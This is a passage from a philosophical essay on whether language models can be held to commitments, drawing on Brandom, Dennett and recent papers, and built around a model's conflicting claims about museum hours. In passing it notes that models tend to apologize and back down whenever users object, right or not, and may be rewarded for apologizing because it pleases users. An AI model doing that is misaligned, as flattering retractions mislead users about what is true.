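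Marchettoni would say they have nothing left to argue about. He thinks deontic attitudes are dispositions that a theorist can describe without normative words. In his example, drivers in a stream of traffic show disapproval by sounding their horns, and the theorist can list the conduct that makes each driver do so, such as someone trying to overtake. He thinks the approach also covers penalties that consist only in a change of status, like the festival ban. He imagines a community in which anyone who neglects a task from one set gets a task from another, then one from a third, and in the end a punishment. The theorist can describe the other members' attitudes as second-order dispositions, meaning dispositions to change how they are disposed to behave toward the offender.

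He extends this to language by giving each speaker a list of five things for every sentence:

- the inferences from it that preserve commitment;
- the inferences from it that preserve entitlement;
- the sentences incompatible with it;
- the situations it can be used to report;
- the actions to which asserting it commits the speaker.

The lists differ between speakers. Ana's list for "The museum is open on Mondays" includes an inference to the king's birthday that another visitor's list lacks. Speakers also differ in how they adjust to what others say. Marchettoni concludes that there are no objective norms for speakers to share, only each person's dispositions, and that "rules themselves disappear."

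This doesn't help Ben, because if there is no fact about whether the model is committed, then by the same reasoning there is none about whether Ana is. Marchettoni also argues that, on such an account, someone could in principle build a machine with all the dispositions needed to take part in conversation, and he finds Brandom's arguments to the contrary unconvincing. The model and Ana would then be in the same position, though not the one Ana wanted for either of them.

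The variation between lists isn't enough to support Marchettoni's conclusion. Brandom expects the lists to vary, and he compares speakers who understand each other to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, who do different things with their feet but dance the same dance. The objection depends on Marchettoni's further claim that a description of dispositions leaves out nothing important. His list of what makes drivers sound their horns leaves out which of the other drivers deserved it. He could reply that "deserved" merely expresses another disposition of whoever uses the word. That reply is consistent and may be enough for someone studying traffic, but it doesn't help a driver who wonders whether she should apologise for sounding her horn, because she could know all her own dispositions and still not know whether she should apologise.

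Fossen accepts that no neutral verdict is available but doesn't think norms disappear as a result. He compares Brandom's social practice to an *agon* (ancient Greek for "contest") in which the contestants also dispute what counts as doing well. He finds it slightly misleading to say that practices "institute" statuses, because this suggests that people make a commitment once and then just have to obey it. In his view, commitments exist while people are holding one another to account, and only from a participant's point of view. What a person is really committed to is therefore always open to challenge.

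He uses this to defend Brandom against Robert Pippin's objection to the story of the queen's shilling. Pippin complained that Brandom's theory makes the drunken recruit a soldier merely because the army's practice counts him as one, when most people would say that the practice illegitimately counted something as a commitment. Fossen replies that the army's interpretation of the practice is only one among several. Suppose neither the recruit nor the officers privately believe that accepting a coin unawares is enough to enlist, though they all keep up the pretence and the recruit expects punishment if he stays away. Fossen calls a practice *farcical* when people behave as if it created commitments but, according to some scorekeeper, it doesn't.

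Ben could say that conversations with chatbots are farcical in this sense. A user types "You told me it was open," the chatbot replies with an apology and new opening hours, and the user accepts it. Outwardly, this looks like holding someone responsible. Ana's sincerity doesn't refute Ben, because the definition concerns how some scorekeeper interprets the practice, and a scorekeeper can see something the participants have missed. But calling the practice farcical is also a claim that Ben has to defend against her, and he can't do so by pointing out that he keeps no score on the model.

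Ana and Ben each believe there is a fact about the model and that the other has it wrong. Only someone who recorded both scores without adopting either would say there are just two scores, and she would leave open which one is right. Jürgen Habermas worried that Brandom's scorekeeper might be someone like her. In *Facts norms and normative facts*, Brandom answers Habermas's question whether scorekeeping includes a genuine second-person point of view or only that of an observer interpreting other people. If scorekeeping were only an observer's notes, it would be hard to see what Ana added by demanding an explanation from the model.

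Fossen's reading leaves only a thin notion of objectivity. Calling a commitment objective means, roughly, that anybody's verdict about it, or everybody's, might be mistaken. This notion is enough to show what is wrong with the short argument, which would make Ana's verdict infallible, but it gives her and Ben no method for reaching agreement.

### A model with a million users

Suppose a million people receive the reply about Mondays. Six hundred thousand hold the model to it, as Ana does, and the others use it as Ben does.

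If any attribution is enough to create a commitment, one person like Ana would do, and the four hundred thousand don't matter. The model also acquires a commitment for every way someone has understood the sentence. If a user reads it as an offer of free admission, the model is committed to free admission. One could soften this by saying that the model is committed *for Ana* and not *for Ben*. But "committed for Ana" can then only mean that Ana takes it to be committed, so the third step of the short argument repeats the second. Ana and Ben also no longer disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one likes a soup and the other doesn't.

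A majority rule would make the model's commitments depend on strangers' attitudes. If the share of users who hold models to what the models say dropped from 51 to 49 per cent, every model would lose its commitments, including any it had toward Ana, though nothing in her conversation had changed. The rule is a numerical version of the community-verdict view, which Brandom rejects.

If only a proper attribution creates a commitment, the number of users who treat the model as committed doesn't settle whether it is, since six hundred thousand people can all be wrong. The model's status is the same whoever is asking, and Ana and Ben really do disagree, as they appear to. This view is much closer to Brandom's, and I think it is the better one. But it means that the users' attitudes, at least those toward this model, don't determine whether it is committed. That depends on whatever makes it proper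 to hold the model to its sentence.

There may not yet be anything that makes it proper or improper to treat the model as committed. People learned whom to hold to a claim by dealing with children, drunks, actors, interpreters and people who talk in their sleep, and what they learned may support Ana in some respects and Ben in others. Similarly, a by-law that bans vehicles from a park may not settle whether electric scooters are allowed until a warden has to decide. Someone who thinks only proper attributions count can say that there is no fact yet about whether the model is committed, and that its users' disagreement is part of how such a fact might be established.

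Another test would be whether an attribution would survive challenge. Ana's would count if she could answer every objection that Ben and the others might appropriately raise. This test still depends on propriety, since otherwise a heckler could cancel a commitment by refusing to be satisfied. It is also unclear when the challenges end. If an attribution has to survive every objection anyone could ever make, nobody will know whether even the guide is committed to anything. If it only has to survive the objections made so far, the model's commitment is provisional and may lapse when somebody thinks of a better objection. Fossen's reading fits the provisional version, in which disagreement among a million users is useful because it produces the objections the attribution has to meet.

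One objection is based on the number of users. A model that tells Ana the museum is open on Mondays may tell somebody else that it is closed. Under the scorekeeping rules, a speaker committed to incompatible claims loses her entitlement to both. If a scorekeeper scored all million conversations together, she would find thousands of conflicts like the one Ana complained about, and the model would soon be committed to almost every claim and entitled to almost none.

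Ana would do better to keep a separate page for each conversation and hold the model only to what it told her. But she would then have to explain why she doesn't treat the guide this way. If he told her that the museum was open and told the next visitor that it was closed, the two of them could go back to him together, and he couldn't excuse himself by saying that these were separate conversations.

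## How does holding a system to its word differ from predicting what it will say?

So far Ben has treated the model as a mindless instrument, like a barometer. He could instead decide that it believes the museum is open on Mondays and wants to be helpful, and so will put the museum into any Monday itinerary he asks for. He would then talk about the model much as Ana does, and he might predict its replies better than before, but he still wouldn't think it owed him an explanation.

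The American philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career describing what Ben would now be doing. Some philosophers who think that language models have beliefs rely on ideas like his. But moving from "the model believes the museum is open" to "the model is committed to the museum being open" requires further argument.

### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of nature to predict, for example, that a dropped clock will fall. From the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will do what its makers built it to do, so we expect the clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation, and which desires it ought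 to have, given its purposes, and we predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

One of Dennett's standard examples is a chess program. A player who has never seen its code can narrow its likely moves to a handful by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. If the program leaves the queen where it is, she may suspect a trap. If no trap appears, she may switch to the design stance and conclude that the programmers made a mistake. If the screen goes dark, she may check the plug.

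Dennett also holds that having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts. This makes him an interpretationist, someone who thinks that to have beliefs and desires is to be well interpreted as having them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson developed a different version, which Brandom summarizes in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (2015). On Davidson's view, other creatures are rational if we can match their noises with our sentences well enough to converse with them and use their claims in our own reasoning.

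Philosophers disagree about how real beliefs are on such a view. *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* discusses the consensus Dennett sketches at the end of his book, that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, although we can't do without talking about them. But Dennett also thinks the intentional stance picks out real patterns. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker phones in an order. If they don't see that the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market, they have missed something real. So when Ben ascribes beliefs to the model, he is doing more than playing along, since anyone can check whether the ascriptions help him predict its replies.

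### Two responses to one contradiction

Both Ben and Ana have to deal with the model's conflicting replies about Mondays, first "open" and later "closed." Ben has three hypotheses. The model may believe that the museum is open, or believe that it is closed, or have no settled belief and answer according to how he words the question. He starts with some confidence in each hypothesis H and updates it after each reply R by Bayes's rule:

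P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / P(R)

Suppose he thinks a model with a settled belief would give the matching answer 95 per cent of the time, and a model without one would give each answer half the time. With made-up starting figures, his confidence changes as follows.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After "open" | After "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it is open | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Believes it is closed | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
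| Has no settled belief | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

After the first reply, Ben was fairly sure the model believed the museum was open. Now he thinks it probably has no view. He has corrected his own opinion, and he can test the new one by rewording the question in new conversations.

Ana doesn't need to choose among Ben's hypotheses. She stops treating the model as entitled to either claim and asks which one it stands by. If a guide had told her both things, he would owe her an answer regardless of whether he had changed his mind, forgotten what he said or never had an opinion.

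Suppose the model apologizes and withdraws its first claim after Ana objects. If models tend to back down whenever users object, whether or not the users are right, this reply is about equally likely under all three of Ben's hypotheses, so his probabilities barely change. The reply matters more to Ana, because it removes the first claim from the model's commitments and settles her complaint. She may still think poorly of the apology, as she would of a guide who always agreed with the last person to speak to him.

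In G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two pieces of paper might contain the same words. But if the man's list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake that he can't fix by changing the list. If the detective wrote "butter" for that purchase, the mistake is the detective's, and he should correct his record. Ben's ascriptions are like the detective's record. Ana's score is more like the shopping list, since she expects the model's later replies to fit what it has already claimed.

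The comparison is not perfect, because Ben can also say what a system ought to do. The chess program ought not to lose its queen for nothing, and a model that contradicts itself falls short of the rationality he assumed when he began predicting it. He can blame the contradiction on bad design and complain to the developers, but he has no reason to complain to the model.

| | Ben predicts | Ana keeps score |
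|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | A reply he did not expect, or a lapse from what a rational system would do | Claims that conflict, or a claim with no reason behind it when she asks for one |
| Whose error it is | Ben's, if he ascribed the wrong belief; the developers', if the software is faulty | The model's, unless she misread it or should not be keeping a page for it |
| What justifies the ascription | It predicts the replies better than rival ascriptions do | The model made the claim, and it is proper to hold the model to its claims |
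| What would defeat it | Predictions that do as well or better without it | Showing that the sentence was not a claim (it was a line in a story, say), or that the model is not answerable for claims |

Suppose an engineer discovers that the model replies "closed" whenever the question contains the plural word "museums." Ben can now predict this reply from the wording, without mentioning beliefs. Ana doesn't have to change her score. If she learned that a guide says "closed" whenever he is tired, she would understand why he contradicted himself, but she would still want to know which claim he stood by. Ben will answer that we have other reasons to think guides are answerable, and that the engineer has explained away the only thing that made the model seem answerable.

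Ana keeps one list of what a speaker takes himself to be committed to and another of what she takes him to be committed to. Lauer points out that only the first helps her predict what he will do next. So although Ben has to rely on his own sense of what follows from what to predict what a believer in Monday opening will say next, this doesn't show that he is keeping score without admitting it.

Ben doesn't need the second. If the model replies "every Monday" but has no information that the king's birthday falls on a Monday, Ben won't ascribe to it the belief that the museum is open that day, because this would lead him to expect a reply he won't get.

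### Who interprets the interpreter?

A road sign is about the town ahead because people put it up and read it that way. Philosophers call being about something *intentionality*, and the sign's is *derived* because it comes from the people who use it. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom argues that a system has only derived intentionality if its having beliefs consists in our finding it useful to treat it as having them. Not all intentionality can be derived. A person's interpretation of a language model is itself about something, and if it got its intentionality from a second interpreter, the second interpreter's would have to come from a third, and so on.

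Brandom stops the regress by appealing to a community whose members interpret one another. Each keeps score of the others' commitments, and together they give their words content without outside help. He calls their intentionality *original*. On this view, what the guide and his visitors say would have meaning even without an anthropologist to interpret it, whereas the model's sentences get their meaning from English speakers.

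Dennett rejects the distinction. One of his examples is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where its owner uses it to accept a local coin of the same size and weight. The inner state that used to register quarters now registers the Panamanian coin, and what it is "about" depends on what people use the machine for. Dennett thinks human beings are in a similar position, because natural selection built them, roughly speaking, to preserve their genes, and their intentionality derives from that process. If he is right, Ana can't lose the argument merely because the model's intentionality comes from somebody else. Brandom could accept the evolutionary account and still point to a difference between creatures that correct one another and machines that only their owners correct.

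But Brandom's account also has an outside interpreter, the theorist who describes the community. If she merely ascribed original intentionality to its members from a distance, their intentionality would seem to come from her. In the last chapter of his book, Brandom answers that an outsider who takes a community to be making claims is already keeping score on its members.

According to Lauer, the outsider can establish that the members are talking without knowing what they are saying, much as a future neurophysiologist could tell from an animal's brain that it is in pain, but not what the pain is like for the animal. Lauer writes that "going normative is going native" because the outsider gets drawn in when she reports *what* the members are saying. She has to judge which of their claims are correct and what follows from them, and she has only her own concepts to judge with.

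Lauer also imagines a visitor from outer space who watches human conversation without joining in and concludes that it is an extremely complicated and meaningless game. The visitor would have missed something real, so Lauer thinks we should stop assuming that nothing exists beyond what an outside observer can see.

Ana can use this to argue that Ben's failure to observe a commitment from outside is no evidence that there isn't one. She can also point out that he says things like "It told me the museum was open," which on Brandom's view looks like the first entry in a record of the model's commitments. Ben can reply that he is interpreting English, not the model. He would also say that a misprinted timetable told him when the museum opens, and he doesn't keep a record of the timetable's commitments. Brandom's anthropologist can't give this reply, because the words she interprets get their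 meaning only from the people she studies.

Ben's reply seems right, though incomplete. Brandom's claim is about interpreting a community, but Ana is talking to a single system that produces sentences in a language people already speak. The claim implies that nobody can interpret speakers without taking part, to some degree, in what they do, but it doesn't imply that anything whose sentences we can interpret is a speaker.

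Ana has a better argument in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, where Brandom calls Davidson's view correct as a *criterion* of rationality. Practices are rational if we can map them onto ours in a way that preserves good inferences. Chat models seem to pass easily, since people converse with them and draw conclusions from their replies. But Brandom thinks the criterion needs a supplement that explains what makes the inferences genuine, which for him is the structure of commitments and entitlements that scorekeepers track. He adds that an assertion that committed its maker to nothing further would be idle.

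So Ana can argue that the model meets the criterion and therefore probably has the structure. Ben can answer that the mapping is suspiciously easy, because the developers trained the model on sentences that scorekeepers wrote. We would expect its sentences to fit ours well whether or not the model is answerable for any of them.

### Dennett on where reasons come from

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom begins with people who already correct one another. In his reply, "The Evolution of 'Why?'", Dennett looks to biological and cultural evolution to explain how such people came to exist.

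*The Evolution of Reasons* (Dennett, 2014) distinguishes two questions that we ask with the word "why." One is how something came about ("how come?"), which we can answer without supposing that it serves a purpose. The other is what it is for. Dennett thinks that there were reasons long before anybody gave one. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since the chick will get more food, but the chick doesn't know it. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales."

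Dennett's account lets Ben talk about the model's reasons without treating it as responsible. Suppose developers reward a model for apologizing when users complain. The model then apologizes because apologies satisfy users, and Ben can say so without supposing that it has admitted anything. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett also separates the norms that members of a society enforce on one another from the norms of engineering, which concern how well a thing works. He compares this to the difference between a good deed and a good tool. Ben applies the engineering norms to the model, while Ana judges its replies as something closer to deeds.

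Brandom had already explained why he doesn't think the history matters much in *Facts norms and normative facts*, his reply to Habermas. He allows that language may have arisen because it helped people survive or cooperate. But once they had it, he writes, "our transformation into discursive creatures swept all such considerations aside." Language let people form goals they could not have had before, so he thinks it is a mistake to explain language by any goal it serves.

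Dennett's question is fair, and Brandom leaves it unanswered when he says the answer wouldn't matter. But even with a complete history of scorekeeping, Ana wouldn't know whether to keep score on the model, just as she wouldn't learn from a history of lending whether she owes the bank money. The history is still indirectly relevant. If the practice of holding one another responsible evolved gradually, there was probably no first scorekeeper, and it would have been hard to say whether some creatures were taking part. Anyone who accepts this should be prepared to find that the model is a borderline case too.

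### Is the scorekeeper only watching?

Habermas worried that Brandom's scorekeeper merely observes other people, because he thought the theory treats the listener as a member of the public assessing a speaker's utterance, and not as "an addressee who is expected to give the speaker an answer." For Habermas, someone who makes an assertion asks the listener for a public yes or no, and the answer creates obligations for both of them.

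Brandom calls this "on the whole a fair characterization" of his view. He points out that a scorekeeper can challenge a speaker as well as observe. He adds that his theory can describe two people who talk face to face and try to reach an understanding. But he doesn't agree that mutual understanding is the point of language, because he doesn't think language as a whole has a point.

The disagreement shows that Ana, unlike Ben, both keeps score and demands an answer. A person can keep score without demanding an answer. If a newspaper prints an interview in which the museum's director promises longer opening hours, readers can hold her to the promise without speaking to her. Similarly, a friend who read the transcript of Ana's conversation with the model could record both of the model's claims and see that they conflict. But Ana can also change the score, which the friend can't do by reading.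 When she asks the model why it thinks the museum is open, its claim needs a defence.

Brandom's other reason for resisting Habermas matters more for language models. He thinks we can make sense of intentions and expectations only where people already make assertions, so he won't explain assertion in terms of what speakers intend or expect. He concludes that people could make claims to one another even if none of them ever spoke in order to get an answer. So a familiar objection to Ana, that the model doesn't intend to tell her anything and doesn't expect a reply, fails at this point in Brandom's theory.

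The objection is very strong on Habermas's view. If the model were a speaker in his sense, its sentence about Mondays would also oblige Ana to respond to it, and hardly any user feels that obligation.

### If language models have beliefs

The simplest way to deny that a model believes anything is to compare it to a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view "bibliotechnism." They answer the objection that models produce new text by arguing that new text can inherit its meaning from old text. They find new names harder to explain. Suppose Ana asks the model to name a walk she has planned, and it suggests "the Heron Loop" and keeps using that name for the walk. No earlier writer had used those words for it, so it isn't clear from whom the model could have inherited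 the reference.

One could explain the new name by supposing that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can readily say this, because they think a system has such attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it does explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could meet this standard, and they do not claim that models are conscious or intelligent. The low standard makes it easier to show that a model has beliefs, but harder to infer from those beliefs that it has commitments, because nobody holds very simple creatures to their word.

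In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein go beyond interpretation. They consider whether models have internal representations, according to several theories of representation, and whether models are disposed to act as something with beliefs and desires would. They are more confident about the representations than about the dispositions. Their approach could settle some of Ben's questions that a transcript leaves open. If researchers found a stable inner state that represented the museum as open and influenced the model's replies, Ben would have a good reason to prefer his first hypothesis to his third.

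Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make the much bolder claim that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that it understands questions and answers them, and argue that a system that can do these things must have many other capacities too. They say their argument doesn't presuppose functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do in a system. They also reject the argument that a model is "just" autocomplete because it works by predicting text, since the same reasoning would imply that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed cotton and linen.

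They also argue against inferring the absence of a mind from poor performance. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, yet no one concludes that they have no thoughts. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one contradiction about Mondays proves that the model believes nothing. But the example also shows that belief differs from commitment, because we are sure that a four-year-old has beliefs, yet we don't hold her to most of her claims the way we hold a museum guide to his.

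If Cappelen and Dever are right, Ana's critics can no longer object that the model doesn't understand her question, or that it merely appears to change its mind. Whether the model is answerable for its claims is a separate question. Cappelen and Dever don't include it in the list of questions that opens their book, which covers understanding, belief, desire, knowledge, intentional action and goals.

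Even someone who is certain about a speaker's beliefs can be mistaken about his commitments. A guide who wants to get rid of a visitor might tell her that the museum is open on Monday when he knows it is shut. To predict whether he will come to work on Monday, we should go by his belief that it is shut. He is still committed to its being open, and his disbelief only makes his conduct worse. A finding that a model's replies don't match its inner states would therefore not show that it has no commitments. Dennett himself thought that being a person takes much more than being predictable from the intentional stance.

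Prediction does not rule out commitment either. Ana may have a friend who is always twenty minutes late. She expects him at 7.20 and plans accordingly, but she is still entitled to an apology when he arrives then, because he said seven. She could treat the model the same way, expecting it to contradict itself about one time in ten and objecting each time it does.

Brandom would accept these examples but deny that belief and commitment are wholly separate. He thinks a belief gets its content from its place in the game of giving and asking for reasons. On this view, if the model believes in the full sense that the museum is open on Mondays, it belongs to a practice in which others can hold it to that claim. Someone who accepts both Brandom's theory and Cappelen and Dever's conclusion should therefore say that models have commitments. Someone who accepts the theory but is convinced that models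 have no commitments can argue that they have no beliefs in the full sense, however well Ben predicts them.

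## Why are parrots and thermometers not committed to anything, and are language models different?

Brandom, following Sellars, distinguishes speakers from things that merely respond to their surroundings. Suppose someone has trained a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, a talking thermometer announces the temperature, and a museum guide points at a vase and says "That's red." All three may be equally reliable. But if the vase is orange, the guide has made a mistake and ought to take the claim back, while nobody thinks a parrot that squawked the same thing ought to correct itself.

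Consciousness doesn't explain why some things are committed and others are not. A parrot sees colours and gets hungry, but it is no more committed to anything than a thermometer, which feels nothing.

### The two parts of a report

For Brandom, an observation report has two parts. The first is a reliable response: the reporter says "red" when, and only when, something red is in front of him. Parrots and thermometers can respond reliably, and in a sense so can iron, which rusts in damp air but not in dry. The second is the response's *inferential role*, the part it plays in reasoning. The guide's remark can serve as a premise. If the vase is red, it is coloured, so it doesn't belong in the cabinet of plain white porcelain. The remark can also be a conclusion, drawn perhaps from a catalogue that lists the vase as scarlet. And it rules out calling the vase green all over. If the trainer had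 also taught the parrot to say "That's green" to any piece of porcelain, it would say both things about the vase, and neither utterance would count against the other.

A speaker can make a claim without being able to explain how she recognizes what she is describing. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom describes an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking, but can't say how. Her saying "Toltec" is still a claim because she knows what follows from it and what it excludes. Marchettoni similarly argues that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't stop a system built on them from being a rational agent. So even if nobody can trace how a model arrived at "red", that alone doesn't show that the model isn't making a claim.

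In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars held that a reporter must also know that her own reports are reliable signs of what she reports. Brandom thinks it is enough if the person keeping score takes her to be reliable. On his version, Ana's model could report museum hours without any opinion about its own reliability, as long as Ana considered it reliable on them.

### The woman who scolded her thermometer

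A woman comes home on a hot afternoon and finds her thermometer showing 12 degrees. She scolds it for contradicting the 30 it showed at lunchtime and demands to know which reading is right.

If treating something as committed were enough to commit it, a person who angrily blamed a thermometer for a wrong reading would give it a commitment. Commitments would then be so easy to acquire that it would hardly matter whether language models had them. To avoid this, a theorist can say that only things that meet certain conditions, such as being able to reason, can be committed. But then the conditions seem to determine what is committed. Anyone who meets them is committed by what she says, anything that doesn't is not, and the attitudes that were supposed to create commitments make little difference.

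A defender of Brandom could argue that a commitment must be a commitment to something, and that on Brandom's view only inferential role can determine what that something is, so a thing without an inferential role can't be committed. But a thermometer's reading has an inferential role. Its owner infers from "12 degrees" that she needs a coat and that the milk will keep on the doorstep. The thermometer draws none of these inferences itself, so the argument excludes it only if whatever has the commitment must be able to do some of the reasoning.

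Brandom seems to think that a call needs more than a proper response to count as an order. In *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI*, an interview with Frápolli and Wischin (2019), he discusses the imaginary builders at the start of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, one of whom calls "Slab!" while the other brings him a slab. He calls this "a vocal game, but not really a verbal game." The call has a proper response, but someone giving a real order has to *say* what the proper response would be, and someone who can't say that the door is shut can't order it shut. By this standard a smoke alarm doesn't tell anyone anything, although everyone knows what to do when it goes off.

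The defender can also say that the woman's attribution isn't proper, as Ana's had to be. He then has to explain why it isn't, and the scorekeeping rules let him do so. When someone challenges a claim, the speaker can give a reason, pass the question to somebody else or take the claim back. Nothing the thermometer does could count as any of these. A guide who says "open" at noon and "closed" at six can tell us whether he is correcting himself or the museum has closed since. But if the needle climbs to 30 after the woman complains, there is no difference between the thermometer withdrawing its claim about the 12 degrees and reporting that the room has warmed up. Its page in her score would therefore be just a list of readings, like Ben's.

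A third reply is that only something that can attribute commitments to others can have commitments itself. This excludes parrots and thermometers, but it needs an argument, because it isn't obvious that having commitments requires the ability to attribute them.

All three replies place a condition on the thing that is to be committed, so they remain open to the objection that these conditions, rather than people's attitudes, explain the commitment. The better response is that conditions and attitudes explain different things. In chess, a bottle cap can stand in for a lost bishop, but a puff of smoke can't, because it won't stay on its square. The players can't change that, but they do decide which bottle cap is the bishop and which is a pawn, and the rules of their game determine how bishops move. Similarly, the ability to reason may determine who can have commitments, while people's attitudes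 determine which acts create them and what they include. For example, the pottery expert's abilities alone don't explain why accepting a coin from a recruiting officer makes her a soldier.

So the attitudes do make a difference, but this answer helps Ana much less than it helps Brandom. She and Ben disagree about whether the model is the kind of thing that can have commitments, and users' attitudes can't settle that, just as chess players can't make smoke stand still by treating it as a piece. Ana could object that people also made the condition, since they built a practice in which a claim needs a defence. They did, but they can't make something meet the condition by treating it as if it does.

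### Apes and computers

Brandom's July 2018 interview contains his most direct remarks on what kinds of thing could meet the condition. He says he is torn, because as a pragmatist he expects intermediate cases, and as a rationalist he wants to know whether something follows or doesn't. On this subject he takes the rationalist side and draws a "sharp, bright line" between creatures that have concepts and creatures that don't.

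Brandom doesn't think chimpanzees are like parrots, but he doesn't credit them with language either. He believes that Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies apes and young children and who spent a year at Brandom's university, has shown that some primates treat one another's behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate. These primates can take up normative attitudes towards each other, which is what the third reply to the thermometer's owner required. But Brandom thinks the speakers of a language must also keep score in the full sense, with separate records of commitments and entitlements, and let both pass from claim to claim and from speaker to speaker. He sees no evidence that apes do this, and he reports that Tomasello agreed.

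Brandom is much more open-minded about computers. He thinks that sapience doesn't depend on sentience, so he rejects the philosopher John Searle's argument that intelligence without feeling makes no sense. He asks whether a computer could join in our practices, using words that we have already made meaningful, and whether a group of computers could give meaning to the messages they sent one another without our help. He finds the second much harder, but sees no reason in principle why either should be impossible. He even calls computers "second-class members of our discursive community" already, because people use them to extend their senses and treat them as reporters, which is roughly how Ben treats a barometer.

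Brandom thought the biggest technical obstacle was that everyday reasoning is *non-monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise can turn a good inference into a bad one. For example, if the museum is open on Mondays, Ana and Ben can go on Monday. If this Monday is also the king's birthday, they can't, unless the museum has announced that it will open for the birthday this year. Nobody could learn this by memorizing a verdict for every case, because twenty facts that may or may not apply give more than a million combinations. A reasoner also has to ignore nearly everything that might upset an inference until someone brings it up, and Brandom thought this ability especially hard to build. He said it "remains to be seen" whether neural networks would be good at it.

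He said this more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Current chat models usually handle sequences like the king's birthday without difficulty, so the obstacle that worried Brandom most now looks much smaller. In September 2025 the University of Zurich held a conference, *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism*, on recent work by Brandom and Ulf Hlobil. André Freitas argued there that language models are not yet formal reasoners but are quite good at *material inferences*, which depend on what the words mean, such as the step from "red" to "coloured". Brandom also spoke, but about the relation between concepts and the world rather than language models.

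### How a language model does on the test

Ana sends the model a photograph of the vase and asks its colour, and the model replies, "That's red." She asks whether the vase is coloured, whether it could also be green all over, and whether it belongs with the plain white porcelain, and the model answers as the guide would. If she says that the catalogue lists it as orange, the model may suggest that the lighting in the photograph is misleading. Leighton gives a simpler example in *Do LLMs Speak?* A model's "The capital of France is Paris" licenses some inferences and blocks others, and the model's replies change when someone challenges the claim.

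A patient trainer could teach a parrot to do some of this, such as answering "Yes" to "Is it coloured?" and "No" to "Is it green?" But the parrot couldn't answer a question the trainer hadn't anticipated, whereas a language model can handle questions that nobody has asked before in quite those words.

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because they thought the models recombined patterns in text without understanding it. Their parrot is almost the reverse of Brandom's, which responds to red things but can't reason about them. A model trained only on text has never responded to a red thing, but it produces sentences about redness that fit together as a reasoner's would. It is in a similar position to a woman blind from birth who knows that red is a colour, that ripe tomatoes are usually red and that nothing is red and green all over.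 We still count her as making claims about tomatoes. She relies on other people to detect red things, and Brandom's account allows this because entitlement can pass from speaker to speaker.

The comparison with the blind woman helps the model's case in only one respect. She can do everything else that speakers do, such as taking a remark back, and it is less clear that a model can. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) treated an answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as a bundle of commitments. He then forced the discussion into morally loaded vocabulary and stipulated an empirical finding that clashed with one of the answer's optimistic premises. The replies stayed coherent and discussed revision, but the system did not "cleanly own withdrawals." He concludes that explanations from current models are tools within our space of reasons and "not yet unambiguous participants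 in it." One answer from one system is too little to generalize from, but withdrawal is the right thing to test. A model easily produces the words "I was wrong." A thermometer's owner couldn't tell a withdrawal from a new reading, and Muhammad's result suggests that it can also be hard to tell a model's withdrawal from a new reply.

### Concepts or a simulation?

Philosophers who accept most of Brandom's theory have drawn opposite conclusions from performances like these. Ryan Simonelli argues in "Sapience without Sentience" (April 2026) that language models are sapient without being sentient. He starts from a strong form of inferentialism, on which (roughly) any word's inferential role, even that of "red", is enough to give it its meaning. He argues that training on text alone is enough to master drawing inferences, so we should credit language models with concepts.

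The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" argues from the same theory that models don't understand language at all. Mirco Sambrotta (2026) defends and extends this argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. He argues that a model's replies only match the patterns that rule-followers produce. The replies include reasons, responses to challenges and withdrawals of claims, but he calls them "simulations of assertion" and "degenerate speech acts" because there is nobody there who could undertake a commitment. They are like a wedding conducted by an actor, where everyone says the right words but nobody gets married.

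Sambrotta also rejects the compromise in *Chatting with Bots* that chatbots, like small children, are partway to making assertions. He thinks a child partly grasps the norms of inference, while a model has instead mastered which words tend to occur together.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over what models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The dispute between Simonelli and Sambrotta doesn't fit this diagnosis neatly, because they share a theory of language. They disagree about what it takes to follow the norms it describes, and Sambrotta's answer depends on how people and models learn.

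He says that adults who correct a child treat her as answerable for what she said, whereas developers only adjust a model's statistics. The arithmetic of training gives him some support. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, set out the step in which developers use people's preferences between pairs of replies to train a second program, the *reward model*, which then guides the training of the chat model. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

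L(θ) = −E[ln σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

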